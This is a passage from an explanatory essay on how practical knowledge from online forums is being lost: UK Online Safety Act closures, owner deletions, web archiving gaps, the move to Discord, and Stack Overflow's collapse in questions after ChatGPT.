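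The three numbers measure different things. Techdirt counted every community on one platform, based on a plan to delete them. The Telegraph's headline combined closures with blocks. *In Memoriam* (2025), a short notice about Brown's list, says the list covers sites and services that closed in the UK because of the Act's risks. In a discussion of the list, *In memoriam* (2025), a reader complained that a platform with 275,000 monthly users appeared as a single entry, almost hidden among sites with 49 and 300 users. Counting each Microcosm community separately would bring the total above 300, though many of them may have had very little activity.

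Brown's list also depends on owners saying publicly why they closed. In March 2025 the blogger Muffett quoted somebody who had just closed a small classic car club's forum for lack of time or capacity. A club like that may never report the closure to anyone who keeps a list, though its threads are where someone would look for advice on an obsolete gearbox. The list also can't include forums that people decided not to start, such as the others that the anime forum's owner had planned and gave up.

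Lists of closed forums can also overcount. Gilbert notes that LFGSS and The Hamster Forum had returned. The campaigners' list includes Ready To Go, a message board for supporters of Sunderland's football club, but Archive Team found recent posts there on March 25, 2025, after the Act took effect. Some entries are servers on the social network Mastodon rather than forums. Others were already in decline. Eastleigh Online, a local site, said its activity had been falling for some time and that the cost of making its messaging features comply was the tipping point.

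With GamingOnLinux's return in 2026, at least three of the best-known closures have been reversed. The public record supports a total of roughly 20 named services that closed or said they would, plus an unknown number of Microcosm communities. This is far fewer than the early coverage implied, but a count of 22 would understate how many communities lost their home.

### Proportionate duties and personal liability

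Early in 2025, Ofcom told small services that they were unlikely to need to close. It says its approach lets each service take steps in proportion to its risks. The government will not exempt small sites altogether, because a small forum may be devoted to suicide or self-harm, or may bring adults and children together. Gilbert adds that the law requires Ofcom to act proportionately, so the chance of action against a harmless hamster forum is "vanishingly small".

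Ofcom's record so far supports him. By October 2025, Ofcom (2025) had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps. The Philosophy Forum's administrator describes the targets as file-sharing services, pornography sites, a suicide forum and the anonymous message board 4chan, and says Ofcom had not pursued any small community forum. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports similar cases from October 2026, when Ofcom began investigating two adult services over intimate images shared without consent. It also cites an Ofcom survey in which only 67% of 125 services had completed an illegal-content risk assessment. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that many services have not completed the assessment, and Ofcom has shown little interest in the small forums among them.

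Critics reply that a low chance of enforcement doesn't help much if the owner is personally liable. Open Rights Group warns that fines could cost operators their homes, and that an operator who defies Ofcom's future directives could face prison. A hobbyist who runs a forum without a company would have to pay any fine out of their own money. Even a modest fine, such as the £20,000 Ofcom imposed on 4chan in October 2025, would take a forum that receives £300 a month in donations more than five years to raise.

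Smith argues more broadly that people should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what a law requires of them. Ofcom's word "unlikely" does not give them that certainty. He also thinks a law written with large, algorithm-driven social media in mind will probably not suit the small services that may make up most of those it covers.

Gilbert is probably right that the legal risk was small, and the critics are right about why owners closed their forums anyway. Unlike a company, a volunteer who loses money on a forum has no profits to weigh against that risk. The risk also looked larger in December 2024, before anyone could see whom Ofcom would pursue.

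The threat most affects people like dee, who live in Britain and intend to obey the law, because foreign sites can ignore Ofcom. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report that providers had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked the UK, and three were still running unchanged.

Open Rights Group wants ministers to exempt sites that are both small and low-risk. This would address the government's objection about suicide forums, which are small but not low-risk. Someone would still have to decide which sites qualify, though a one-page declaration might be enough for a hamster forum. Gilbert doubts that reducing the paperwork is worth the effort, given how few forums closed.

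### How much practical knowledge was lost

In the best-known cases, the knowledge was only temporarily unavailable. GamingOnLinux's threads were missing briefly, and The Hamster Forum's for about two months. LFGSS, which a cyclist on another forum remembered as having "some very useful information", has also returned.

The threads from HEXUS and from the Microcosm communities that did not move are probably gone for good from the public web. The same may be true of the Green Living Forum, which had collected just under 500,000 posts about sustainable living since 2006. Its owners pointed members to another forum, but members who move usually leave their old answers behind. Eastleigh Online launched a replacement site without any of the old posts or accounts, for privacy reasons. Archivists and AI developers may still have copies of some of this material.

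The Act did not require anyone to delete old threads. The Philosophy Forum moved to new software and turned its old discussions into a static archive, with redirects so that existing links still work. Its administrator had to write custom code to do this. GamingOnLinux kept a simpler read-only archive, to which nobody can add illegal posts. The owners who deleted everything were also avoiding the cost and trouble of maintaining an archive.

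Costs like these can close a forum even without the Act. BikeRadar, a cycling magazine's website, closed its forum on March 17, 2025, the first day of enforcement, and planned to delete every post by April 14. The forum had served hundreds of thousands of cyclists since 2007. In *Bike Radar forum refugees*, one former member blames the Act, but the publisher cited rising operating costs and did not mention the law. If the publisher's account is right, far more cycling threads disappeared that month through an ordinary business decision than through the temporary closure of LFGSS. BikeRadar promised to turn its members' most common questions into articles. Other cycling sites are most likely to have answered those questions already, while the rarer ones were due to be deleted with the rest of the forum.

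## The deletion of the Digital Press forum

Cost alone can also end a forum that has no legal problems. In April 2026, Joe Santulli, the owner of Digital Press, a site about classic video games and hardware, told his hosting company to destroy the forum's server. The forum was about 25 years old and cost $42 a month to host.

Time Extension's *Thanks For Destroying Your Own Legacy* (2026) quotes the site's webmaster, Sean Robinson, at length. Santulli emailed Robinson on April 2 to say he was about to delete the forum. Santulli assumed he had read the email, and the server was gone by about April 5. Robinson, who had struggled for three years with poor health and failing computers, did not notice the email until about April 10. According to Robinson, Santulli had wanted to close the forum since about 2010 because of hosting costs and technical trouble, and kept it going only because its fans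 asked him to. This is Robinson's side of the story, though it is fairly generous to Santulli.

The forum's threads probably still exist, but the public can't read them. The webmaster wrote that everything "online-only" was lost, but also that the loss covers data after March 22, which makes sense only if somebody has a copy from about that date. He was looking into reopening the forum, or at least publishing an archive of the posts on several sites, but neither seems to have happened yet. Time Extension's writer, who had used the forum for advice on connecting old consoles to a screen and for secrets hidden in old games, concludes that two decades of information have vanished, which may overstate the loss.

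### One owner and one account

The webmaster had reason to make copies because of an outage several years earlier, whose timeline he posted in the thread *Digitpress.com Gone* on another gaming board. Santulli forgot to pay the company that hosted everything on the site except the forum, and on October 10 all of it disappeared. The webmaster emailed him, called a number that no longer worked, then called the museum Santulli helps run and got a number meant for salespeople. Santulli texted a phone that could not receive texts and paid the bill for a different website. They took ten days to fix the problem. Afterwards the webmaster planned to make more backups and look into moving an offline copy of the forum to newer software.

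Thousands of people wrote the posts, but Santulli was the hosting company's customer, and the company acted on his instructions. Members generally keep the copyright in their posts, which lets them republish them elsewhere but does not oblige an owner to keep hosting them or to hand over a copy. The owner usually controls the domain name too. If its registration lapses, even a forum restored from a complete backup has to reopen at a new address, and every old link breaks.

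Other sites are short of people with the technical skill to run them. TASVideos' *An Update to Site Administration* describes an administrator who had become increasingly hard to reach and was the only person able to maintain the site's software. In May 2026 the owner of VFRDiscussion, a motorcycle forum, gave up on the site. *VFRDiscussion Fini* (2026) reproduces his explanation that he spent a weekend trying to fix an upgrade and ended up with a server that would not start. A member adds there that the automated backup had stopped working a year earlier.

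Forum owners often discover that a backup is bad only when they need it. In *Restore of the forum* (2026), a software company's moderator explains that somebody deleted the forum's data by mistake on March 13. The most recent backups would not restore, so every thread from 2026 was lost. In *68kmla MIA*, a member of a forum about vintage Macintosh computers recalls that it lost its posts from February to July 2021 because a fault had been corrupting the database for months and the backups had copied the damage.

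The D programming language forum had a better fallback because it runs on a newsgroup. Newsgroup readers often keep messages on their own computers, while members of an ordinary web forum rarely have copies. When a failed upgrade lost some messages, Bright (2023), in *Forums are back up!*, asked anyone who still had them to send them in.

### Closing with notice

Techlore, a two-person team that makes videos and podcasts about online privacy, gave its forum members far more warning. The companion post *What's Next for Techlore in 2026* (Fisher, 2025) dates the announcement of the forum's closure to December 16, 2025. The forum became read-only at once, and the team planned to delete all user data automatically on June 1, 2026. Techlore said it could not give the forum the attention it needed while also campaigning on privacy laws. Members could download their data or anonymize their accounts,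 and had five and a half months to copy useful threads.

Advance notice of a closure helps only if somebody copies the posts in time. The publisher of RPG Maker, a program for making role-playing games, announced in June 2026 that its official forums would become read-only on June 18 and go offline on December 11. PC Gamer's *RPG Maker forums are closing* (2026) puts the total at 1.4 million posts. The publisher planned no public archive and told users to save what they wanted. The section on older versions of the program alone has 45,600 threads, which would take one person 760 hours to save at one a minute. One developer wrote that whenever they got stuck making the game *Look Outside*, they found help in an old thread there. The publisher is opening a new forum, but it will start without those answers. The 20-year-old forums for the racing game series Forza also closed with no plan to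 archive them, according to KitGuru's *Forza Forums celebrates its 20th anniversary by shutting down the site*.

Millington argues in *Now Would Be A Bad Time To Close Your Forum* that companies throw away something valuable when they close their forums. Forums hold odd cases and workarounds that a firm's own staff may never have thought of, and a language model can now turn this material into a support assistant, even if few people still post. Millington advises companies on their forums, so he has an interest in keeping them open, but the argument is plausible for a software publisher. A publisher could even close its public forum and use a private copy this way. The argument doesn't apply to someone like Santulli, who paid the bill himself and had no product to support.

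Competitive pinball players fared better. gdd (2026) explained in *The Future of Tilt Forums* that discussion had moved to chat services and almost stopped on the forum, while hosting costs kept rising. On September 1 he replaced the forum software with a static archive. Anyone can download the whole archive, including a version with details about each post, and he invited people to "train your models" on it. He moved the players' guides to each machine's rules to a separate site, where players can keep editing them. PC Gamer's *A 27-year-old tech forum with over 100,000 Warcraft 3 modding threads* reports that The Helper, a forum about modifying the game Warcraft 3, also promised an archive when it announced its closure.

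### Bringing an old forum back

A neglected forum can recover if its database survives. In *Resurrection*, lucas (2026) describes spending several days rescuing a four-wheel-drive forum for a friend. The forum ran on vBulletin 3.7.4, software from late 2008, and intruders had planted malicious files in its folders.

He backed up the database and files, then built a new forum at a separate address for testing. The only current option he could find was phpBB, a free program, because an old version still had a converter for vBulletin databases of that age. He imported the posts into the old version and then upgraded it. The converter crashed repeatedly, garbled hundreds of quotations and lost the settings that controlled who could see what. He repaired the quotations and settings, and replaced the code for embedded videos, which relied on the defunct Flash player. He left out the members' profile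 pictures because the folders holding them contained suspicious files.

The posts, user accounts and categories came back in May 2026. Digital Press also used vBulletin, and its webmaster had considered the same move to phpBB, so its forum could probably be restored from a March 22 copy in much the same way. Waiting makes this harder because the restoration depends on a converter that somebody happened to keep.

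### What web archives copy and what they miss

Without the database, people have to rely on copies of the public pages. Three projects make most of these copies. Common Crawl keeps mainly the text and code of pages and few images. The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, stores dated copies of pages along with the pictures it can fetch. Its crawlers visit many sites automatically, and anyone can submit a page. Archive Team tries to copy entire sites that are shutting down by splitting the work among volunteers' computers, and it passes the results to the Internet Archive. Archive Team's crawlers were soon copying the RPG Maker forums.

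Copies of forums tend to have the same gaps:

- Attachments, such as wiring diagrams and software patches, may open only for members. In *68kmla MIA*, collectors of old Macs thought that even a copy without them would be a great help to future hobbyists.
- Images often sit on another company's server. In 2017 the image host Photobucket stopped showing free users' pictures on other sites, which left repair threads all over the web with gaps where the photographs had been.
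- Pages behind a login are out of reach. NickHope (2026), in *This Forum into the Internet Archive Wayback Machine*, urged users of the video editor VEGAS Pro to save its forum in the last days before it closed, but the private section for people testing new versions could not go into the Wayback Machine.
- Long threads run over many pages, and a crawler may take only the first. The confirmed fix is often on the last, as in the lathe thread.

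Modern forum software makes long threads even harder to save because it loads replies as the reader scrolls. In *Techlore shut down its forum*, members of another privacy board discuss whether a saved page would be missing the replies that had not loaded. One points out that crawlers usually receive a plainer version of the page, and another that a program can request the posts directly from the forum's software. According to *Important*, a member of a board about social networks had done this for a different closed forum, and participants in that discussion could still navigate the archived site "somewhat".

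A saved thread can also be very hard to find. One VEGAS Pro user asked NickHope whether search engines include results from the Internet Archive. Search engines mostly don't, and the Wayback Machine works best for people who already know a page's address. Someone who knows only that their video freezes on export is unlikely to find the thread that explains why.

The best-known figures on vanished pages come from the Pew Research Center's *Nearly 40% of web pages from 10 years ago* (Silva, 2024). Pew found that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, along with a quarter of all pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, so it could not count pages that Common Crawl had never saved, which probably include many obscure forum threads. The figures also cover every kind of page, and some pages missing from their original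 addresses may survive in archives.

### Blocking the Internet Archive to stop AI

Some sites now turn away the Internet Archive's crawlers because AI companies they have blocked could read the same pages in the Wayback Machine. Reddit gave this reason in August 2025 when it limited the archive to crawling Reddit's homepage. Many American local news outlets also restrict the archive.

The EFF argued in March 2026 that such blocks won't stop AI and will erase the web's historical record. In an article on crawling rules that Techdirt republished in June, Noble accepts that publishers have reason to fear losing advertising and licensing income, but wants them to weigh this against the value of the archive's historical copies.

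Publishers are right that the archive offers a way around their blocks. But a scraper that hides its identity can still go to the site directly, while the Internet Archive's crawlers identify themselves and are easy to turn away. Blocking therefore works best against the least harmful crawler. It is also less risky for a newspaper than for a forum, since a newspaper normally keeps its own back issues. If a forum's owner blocks the archive and later deletes the server, no public copy may remain.

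### What a model keeps after the thread is gone

In *Will digitalFAQ forum be preserved in the years to come?*, sonycollector (2026) asked about backups for a forum on video restoration. Its administrator, lordsmurf, replied that he backs up the database every day and has arranged for others to inherit the site. He added that AI bots had taken so much from the web that its content was already "backed up" in a way, though a model hallucinates when people ask for it. He made this remark in passing and gave no examples.

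Deleting a thread does not change a model already trained on it. The only sure way to remove the thread's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the influence. Techlore could promise to delete its members' data from its own server, but not from models already trained on their public posts.

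A collector might ask a chatbot why an old console shows no picture on a modern television, and the chatbot might recommend a particular resistor because someone on Digital Press once reported that it worked. While the forum was online, the collector could look for the thread and might find a later reply warning that the fix damages one version of the circuit board. Now the collector can't see who gave the advice, whether they had tried it, or whether anyone corrected them. If the chatbot cites a thread, the collector can't tell from a dead link whether the thread once existed or the model made it up.

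Such an answer could be based on human experience, but no reader could show that it was. The webmaster could perhaps check it against his copy, and an AI developer could search its stored pages, but the collector can do neither. No one knows how often this happens. Because models are weak on rarely documented details, much of what appeared only on Digital Press may have left no usable trace in them. Testing this would require comparing a model's answers with the deleted threads. Researchers could run this kind of test on Tilt Forums, whose old posts anyone can still download.

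## The Chaos Engine and the move from open forums to Discord and invite-only sites

After a forum closes, its members often keep talking somewhere outsiders can't read. The Chaos Engine was a forum for people who make video games. A commenter in *In Memoriam* describes it as somewhere to "discuss, moan, and celebrate fellow and former colleagues". On December 21, 2024, five days after dee's announcement about LFGSS, its administrators announced that they would take it offline and remove its content on March 16, 2025, the day before enforcement of the Online Safety Act began. They set up an invite-only successor site and a server on the chat service Discord.

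The public record of this move consists mainly of an entry in Archive Team's list and that one comment, whose writer blames the Act. Only people with an account could read the announcement, although anyone could see previews of posts. Because the forum was already partly closed, outsiders probably lost little that they had been able to read. Members may have lost more, since it is unclear whether the old threads went to the new site.

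### XeNTaX, a modding community that split

XeNTaX left a fuller record. Its members work out how video games store their pictures, sounds and text. Studios rarely document this, and people need to know it to translate or modify a game. XeNTaX began when two hobbyists, known as Mr. Mouse and Captain Corney, modified games for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. The community's own tool can unpack more than 100 game file formats.

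Data Horde's *Without being exploited* (2023), an article written for archivists, traces the last months of the XeNTaX forum. In May 2023 word spread that the forum would close for lack of money. On October 6 XeNTaX announced that it would shut down at the end of the year and encouraged members to join its Discord server. Outsiders rushed to copy the forum, and there was a short fundraiser to cover its costs. The forum closed early, on November 3, and its address began redirecting to ResHax, a new forum with a different owner.

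Five days later the two groups agreed to separate. Richard Whitehouse, an administrator of the Discord server, explained on XeNTaX's website that ResHax would continue in the old spirit, while the server would become stricter and cater to people who do the work. He planned to choose contributors by hand for special roles, create channels for those roles and ban requests from anyone who had made no effort themselves.

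The public could still ask questions on ResHax, and copies of many old posts survive. But outsiders could no longer see new work by the developers who stayed on the server, and nobody can measure that loss from outside.

### What changes when a thread becomes a chat channel

Discord launched in 2015, at first mainly for people playing games together. A Discord "server" is a group's space on the company's machines, divided into channels by subject. An ordinary channel is one long list of messages in chronological order. Suppose the lathe owner with the hidden pivot pin had asked for help in one.

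Other lathe owners would then have trouble finding the answer. Forum software usually helps search engines. Discourse, a widely used forum program, detects their crawlers and sends them a plain page with the full text and links to the rest of the thread. A Discord channel gives an ordinary crawler no such page. According to Answer Overflow, which makes a tool for publishing Discord answers on the web, someone whose question has been answered only in a Discord server searches the web, finds nothing and looks for a place to ask. They may find an invitation link, which may have expired. If it works, they join and search again inside the server, and still may not find the answer.

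Some servers are easier to enter because Discord lists them in a public directory, where people can read messages without joining. Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025), in *Discord Unveiled*, counted 31,673 listed servers in November 2024. Each has at least 1,000 members, though, and a group for owners of one make of lathe might never reach that size.

Inside a Discord server, new messages push an answer out of view. The lathe owner came back later to explain the pivot pin, and on a forum that post sits at the end of the same thread. In a busy channel it would appear far below the question, with other conversations in between. Aftermath's *One Last Time, Discord Is Not A Suitable Replacement For Forums* compares Discord to "a river that never stops running", which suits people who are present at the same time but not those who come later. Discord has a search box, but one user complained that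 searching for an error code misses messages that give the same code in a shorter form. Discord also has channels that give each question its own thread, which solves much of the problem for members, but outsiders still can't find the threads.

People who can't find an answer ask again, and the regulars either repeat themselves or tell the newcomer to read the pinned messages. Answer Overflow now sells AI answers to repeat questions, drawn from a community's own messages, and offers them in *Bringing Discord To The Web*, its page for a Discord community of programmers who use the web tool React. Members can also solve a problem in a voice call, which Discord doesn't record automatically, so the solution may leave no text.

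Finally, one company holds the messages. When the online game New World closed its forum, people who run forums discussed the decision in *New World sluit communityforums*. One called Discord a "black hole for information" and pointed out that you don't own or host a Discord server. Lucas could copy the database behind the four-wheel-drive forum, but the administrator of a Discord server has no database to copy. Messages held by one company have been lost before. The forums of CompuServe, once the biggest online service, are permanently lost, according to an essay on the *DiggDead* (2026) page of the gaming blog Set Side B.

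Some closed forums held little expertise. One participant in the New World discussion who had used the game's forum remembered mostly endless fighting between users.

### Why people move anyway

Owners usually say that they are following their members. In a 2024 notice, Behaviour Interactive said that the forum for its game *Meet Your Maker* had always held only a small fraction of the community's conversations. DECA, which runs Star Trek Online and two other games, gave a similar reason for moving three forums to Discord. Members also set up Discord groups themselves. When RPG Maker's publisher gave a week's notice that its forum would become read-only, one member hastily created a group, and more than 700 people joined within a week.

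Discord is also free, and the company maintains the machines and handles most of the defense against bots. That would have spared Joe Santulli the monthly bill and technical trouble of the Digital Press forum, and Russ Morrissey most of the work of fending off bots at EN World. Some administrators also hope the company will take on the legal duties that British forum owners feared.

Registration also puts people off forums. In *Stolen from 2009scape Discord uwu*, a developer of an open-source game says people hate signing up for new sites. Someone who already has a Discord account can join another group in a few seconds.

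Discord also gives people control over who takes part. Young people interviewed for *A Party That Never Stops* (2025) liked choosing their servers and the people in them, rather than having an algorithm choose. They also liked that a community could ban "toxic" members, and that anyone unhappy with a server could join another on the same topic. The researchers noted that the same powers can exclude people.

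These advantages appeal to experts as well as teenagers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which drew on interviews with developers of 14 open AI models, found that Discord was popular for sharing knowledge and that Slack, a similar service for workplaces, was also common. Some practical knowledge of how to build AI models is therefore in chat rooms too.

### How much of the shift came before ChatGPT

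People had been leaving forums for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Usenet, an older system, was already falling out of favor by the late 1990s as web forums grew, according to Tedium. Reddit let users create their own communities in 2008, and Facebook relaunched its groups in 2010. Both gave hobbyists a place to talk without having to run a server.

Programmers were early to move to chat. *Communication in Open-Source Projects* (2018) examined 400 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found newer chat services such as Gitter and Slack in 13.25% of them and mailing lists in 7.2%. The researchers concluded that chat was replacing the lists. *How Are Communication Channels on GitHub Presented to Their Intended Audience?* (May 2022) quoted one project that pointed people who wanted to chat to two Discord servers about the programming language Rust.

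People were already complaining about forums moving to Discord by 2021. On Discourse's own support forum, a topic titled "Please stop closing forums and moving people to Discord" drew 30 replies, the last in December 2021. Yahoo Answers, a huge general question site, closed the same year.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, conclude that AI sped up a decline it did not start. They cite layoffs at the company behind Stack Overflow as coming before the AI trend, but these happened in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The closure of Yahoo Answers and the dates above support the conclusion better.

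The size of the earlier shift is much harder to estimate. The figures for 2018 cover software projects, whose members probably adopted chat sooner than lathe owners did, and compare chat with mailing lists rather than forums. Aquino and colleagues found that 2024 was the busiest year in their Discord data. But the directory mostly lists servers that are still active, and some servers delete old messages, so the data understates activity in earlier years.

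The owners also gave reasons other than AI for closing their forums. XeNTaX closed over money, The Chaos Engine closed over a law, and the game companies closed theirs because their players were elsewhere. Romhacking.net, a 20-year-old site for modified and translated versions of old games, comes closest to an exception. In GamesRadar+'s *20-year-old romhack site that was a treasure trove of Pokemon fan games*, the site's founder, Nightcrawler, complains that bots and people who abused its resources had drowned out everybody else, but also says the site was less necessary now that people had many other places to talk.

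AI has since added reasons to leave open forums. Scrapers make open sites more expensive to run, and people who worry about AI training have a motive to post where scrapers can't easily go.

### Getting answers back out of Discord

Answer Overflow's tool copies help channels to ordinary web pages that search engines can index. The React programmers use it, and so does Universal Blue, a project that builds versions of the Linux operating system. In *Need help?*, a project member links to the archive and hopes to extend it to every channel.

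Answer Overflow asks users for consent before their messages appear outside Discord. This respects the writers, but a page could show a question without its answer if the person who solved it never agreed. The tool also covers only servers whose administrators install it. AI scrapers can read the public pages too, so a community can't use this method to reach people searching the web while keeping its answers from AI companies.

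Aquino and colleagues found the directory's servers by searching for every combination of up to four letters and numbers, then chose a tenth of them at random. Over about two weeks, they downloaded every public message in those 3,167 servers through Discord's interface for programmers, without asking users individually. The dataset contained 2.05 billion messages from 4.7 million accounts. The researchers replaced usernames with invented ones and scrambled the ID numbers, but acknowledged that this could not guarantee anonymity. They listed building chatbots for particular subjects as one possible use of the data.

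That use looks less promising because anyone looking for lost repair threads in the data would have to search through a lot of chatter. Bots wrote 17% of the messages, and the most active was a poker bot. The word "gaming" appeared in 15% of the servers' descriptions and "minecraft" in 12%, compared with 1.2% each for "modding" and "programming", though descriptions are a rough guide to what people discuss.

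The researchers said they had followed Discord's rules and used only groups that its terms treat as public. But in Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, a company spokesperson says that scraping without written permission breaks its terms, even though the researchers had tried to protect people's identities. Gizmodo itself objected that users had neither known nor consented. Around the same time, a programmer released Searchcord, a tool that showed chat histories without hiding who wrote them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*.

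Spy Pet, an earlier service, did more obvious harm. It collected messages from about 14,000 servers and sold access to them for as little as $5. According to 404 Media's *Discord Shuts Down Spy Pet Bots That Scraped, Sold User Messages*, Discord banned its accounts the week after the outlet reported on the service. In 404 Media's *Spy Site Selling Discord Messages Linked to Kiwi Farms*, someone whose messages were on the site says multiple people had used information from it to harass them.

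### Whether a community may keep its knowledge to itself

Harassment of this kind is the best argument for closed groups. The separated fathers of Dads With Kids, who moved to Discord, may write about their children and former partners. Game developers on The Chaos Engine discussed colleagues, and probably employers too. Somebody could lose a job if a search engine indexed such posts under a recognizable name. Set Side B's essay mostly laments the loss of open forums, but it accepts that hiding from general search helps protect vulnerable people.

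Whitehouse wrote that he and many other developers had stopped publishing their findings because others exploited their work. Companies used it, sometimes in breach of its license. Other people sold files they had extracted with the developers' tools, or claimed credit for them. Whitehouse didn't mention AI, but his argument also applies to it. A company that trains a model on a forum doesn't pay or credit the person who worked out a file format, and the model may then answer questions that would once have brought new members to the forum.

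Mr. Mouse told archivists that members had consented to the XeNTaX forum's terms but not to having their posts on other sites, and he asked the archivists to remove his own posts. He made an exception for the Internet Archive, which usually takes pages down on request. One reader of Data Horde's article replied that many of the posters were no longer active, or even alive, so nobody could ask for their consent. Another found it ironic that a community built on taking apart other people's copyrighted games should object to copying.

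Mr. Mouse had a good claim to his own posts but a weaker one to everyone else's. People who answered a stranger's question on a public forum presumably wanted strangers to read their answers, and a copy lets them. But no one owes the public an answer they haven't written yet, so Whitehouse is entitled to share his next discovery only with people he trusts.

That choice makes it harder for newcomers to learn. Whitehouse insisted that anyone with a genuine desire to learn would be welcome, whatever their skill. But many people learn from a forum by reading it for months before they post, and in a closed channel they have to prove themselves first. Chatbots can't pass on what was said there if they had no access to it. The community may also attract fewer contributors. The 2009scape developer says that after the project moved from GitHub to GitLab, a less popular code-hosting site, new contributors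 found it at about half the previous rate. That is one person's estimate. Both sites are public, so the drop might be larger for a group that search engines can't index at all.

Closed groups also get less privacy than they may expect. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) points out that Discord doesn't use end-to-end encryption for text messages. The company can therefore read what a group has hidden from everybody else. A community that moves there to avoid AI training is relying on Discord to keep scrapers out and never to sell the messages or train on them itself.

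Some groups separate their conversations from their answers. 2009scape has a Discord server, but its developers answer questions only on the project's forum so that people can search for the answers later. This wouldn't satisfy Whitehouse, who objects to giving the answers away, but it would suit a group that wants privacy for its members and doesn't want to hide what they know about fixing things.

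## Stack Overflow and which questions stopped being asked

Anyone can still read Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, without an invitation or a login. Its license also lets anyone copy its roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But programmers have almost stopped adding to them. They posted 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1,442 in July 2026.

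Stack Overflow opened in 2008. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor, says that the bloggers Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded it in reaction to Experts Exchange, which charged people to read answers that other programmers had written for free. They also wanted to fix a problem with ordinary forums, where a working answer may be on page five of a thread, below dozens of replies such as "same here". Stack Overflow ranks answers by votes, and moderators close duplicate questions, so that each page can serve as a reference for years. People who write good answers also earn reputation points from votes.

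### The monthly count

Anyone can query a copy of Stack Overflow's database through a public tool called the Data Explorer. The monthly averages below are calculated from the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
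| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. The count fell to 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,076 in June 2026, then rose slightly in July.

The former contributor also counted the questions through the site's API and got 207,189 for March 2014 and 1,346 for July 2026. Both methods leave out deleted questions, so deletions between the two counts probably explain the small differences. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026) puts the count below 1,000 a month by late October. That would fit the trend, but the post comes from an account called "hermes-bot", which suggests a program wrote it. July is the latest month with two counts that nearly agree.

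Pang and colleagues report 25,566 questions for December 2024, but in August 2026 the Data Explorer showed 17,938 for the same month. If both figures come from the same database, moderators, askers and the site's automatic clean-up deleted 30% of that month's questions in under two years. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the real fall in monthly questions since 2014 is probably steeper than the 99.3% calculated from current figures.

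Productics' *Public Knowledge Will Survive in Exactly One Place* gives 6,309 questions for January 2026 without naming a source, while the Data Explorer gives 2,910.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Between 2016 and 2022 the yearly total fell by 39%. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014. The former contributor dates the sustained decline to March 2018, when there were 14.2% fewer questions than in March 2017.

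One cause was the site's rules. Around 2014 moderators began clearing out duplicates and weak questions faster. They could close a newcomer's question within minutes and link to an eight-year-old thread about a different situation. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, a vice president at the company, wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. The site's success may have been another cause, since a site that answers each common question once gradually has fewer left to answer, although new programming tools keep creating more.

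Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content also affected the figures, so AI can't explain the whole fall after 2022. But the yearly total fell by only 28% from 2020 to 2022, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Unfriendly moderation could explain this acceleration only if it had become far worse each year, so better AI models are a more likely reason.

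### The first six months after ChatGPT

The most careful attempt to separate ChatGPT's effect from the decline already under way covers only ChatGPT's first six months. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were Mathematics, for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, for research-level ones, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

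The method, called difference-in-differences, asks how much more Stack Overflow changed than the comparison sites did. The researchers fitted this equation to weekly counts of questions and answers from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0) + error

The site effect accounts for some sites always being busier than others, and the week effect accounts for anything that affects all of them at once, such as the New Year holiday. The estimate of β, which measures the remaining difference, is -0.163. Since e to the power of -0.163 is 0.85, posting on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower than it would have been if it had moved in step with the other sites. The gap grew as people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by late April 2023. For questions alone, the average gap was 10%, with weaker statistical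 evidence.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. They had been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the drop equaled nearly three years of decline at the earlier rate.

The estimate assumes that activity on the sites would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. It had done so in the months before ChatGPT's release, and the result held when the researchers dropped the Russian and Chinese sites. People in those countries could get around the restrictions, and some mathematicians probably used ChatGPT, so Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound.

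The comparison stops before 2024 because by then Russia and China had capable models and models had become much better at mathematics, so no site could reliably show what would have happened without AI. The reliable estimate covers only the first quarter of the decline. The case that AI caused the rest depends on the timing, which questions disappeared, and the lack of a better explanation.

### Who left, and which languages lost most

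Posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 20% relative to the comparison sites. Posts by people with more than 100 fell by about 15%, and first posts by only 8%. Burtch and colleagues, who used a different comparison, found that newer users accounted for most of the decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but don't resolve it. The disagreement matters because a site that loses beginners eventually loses the experts some of them would have become.

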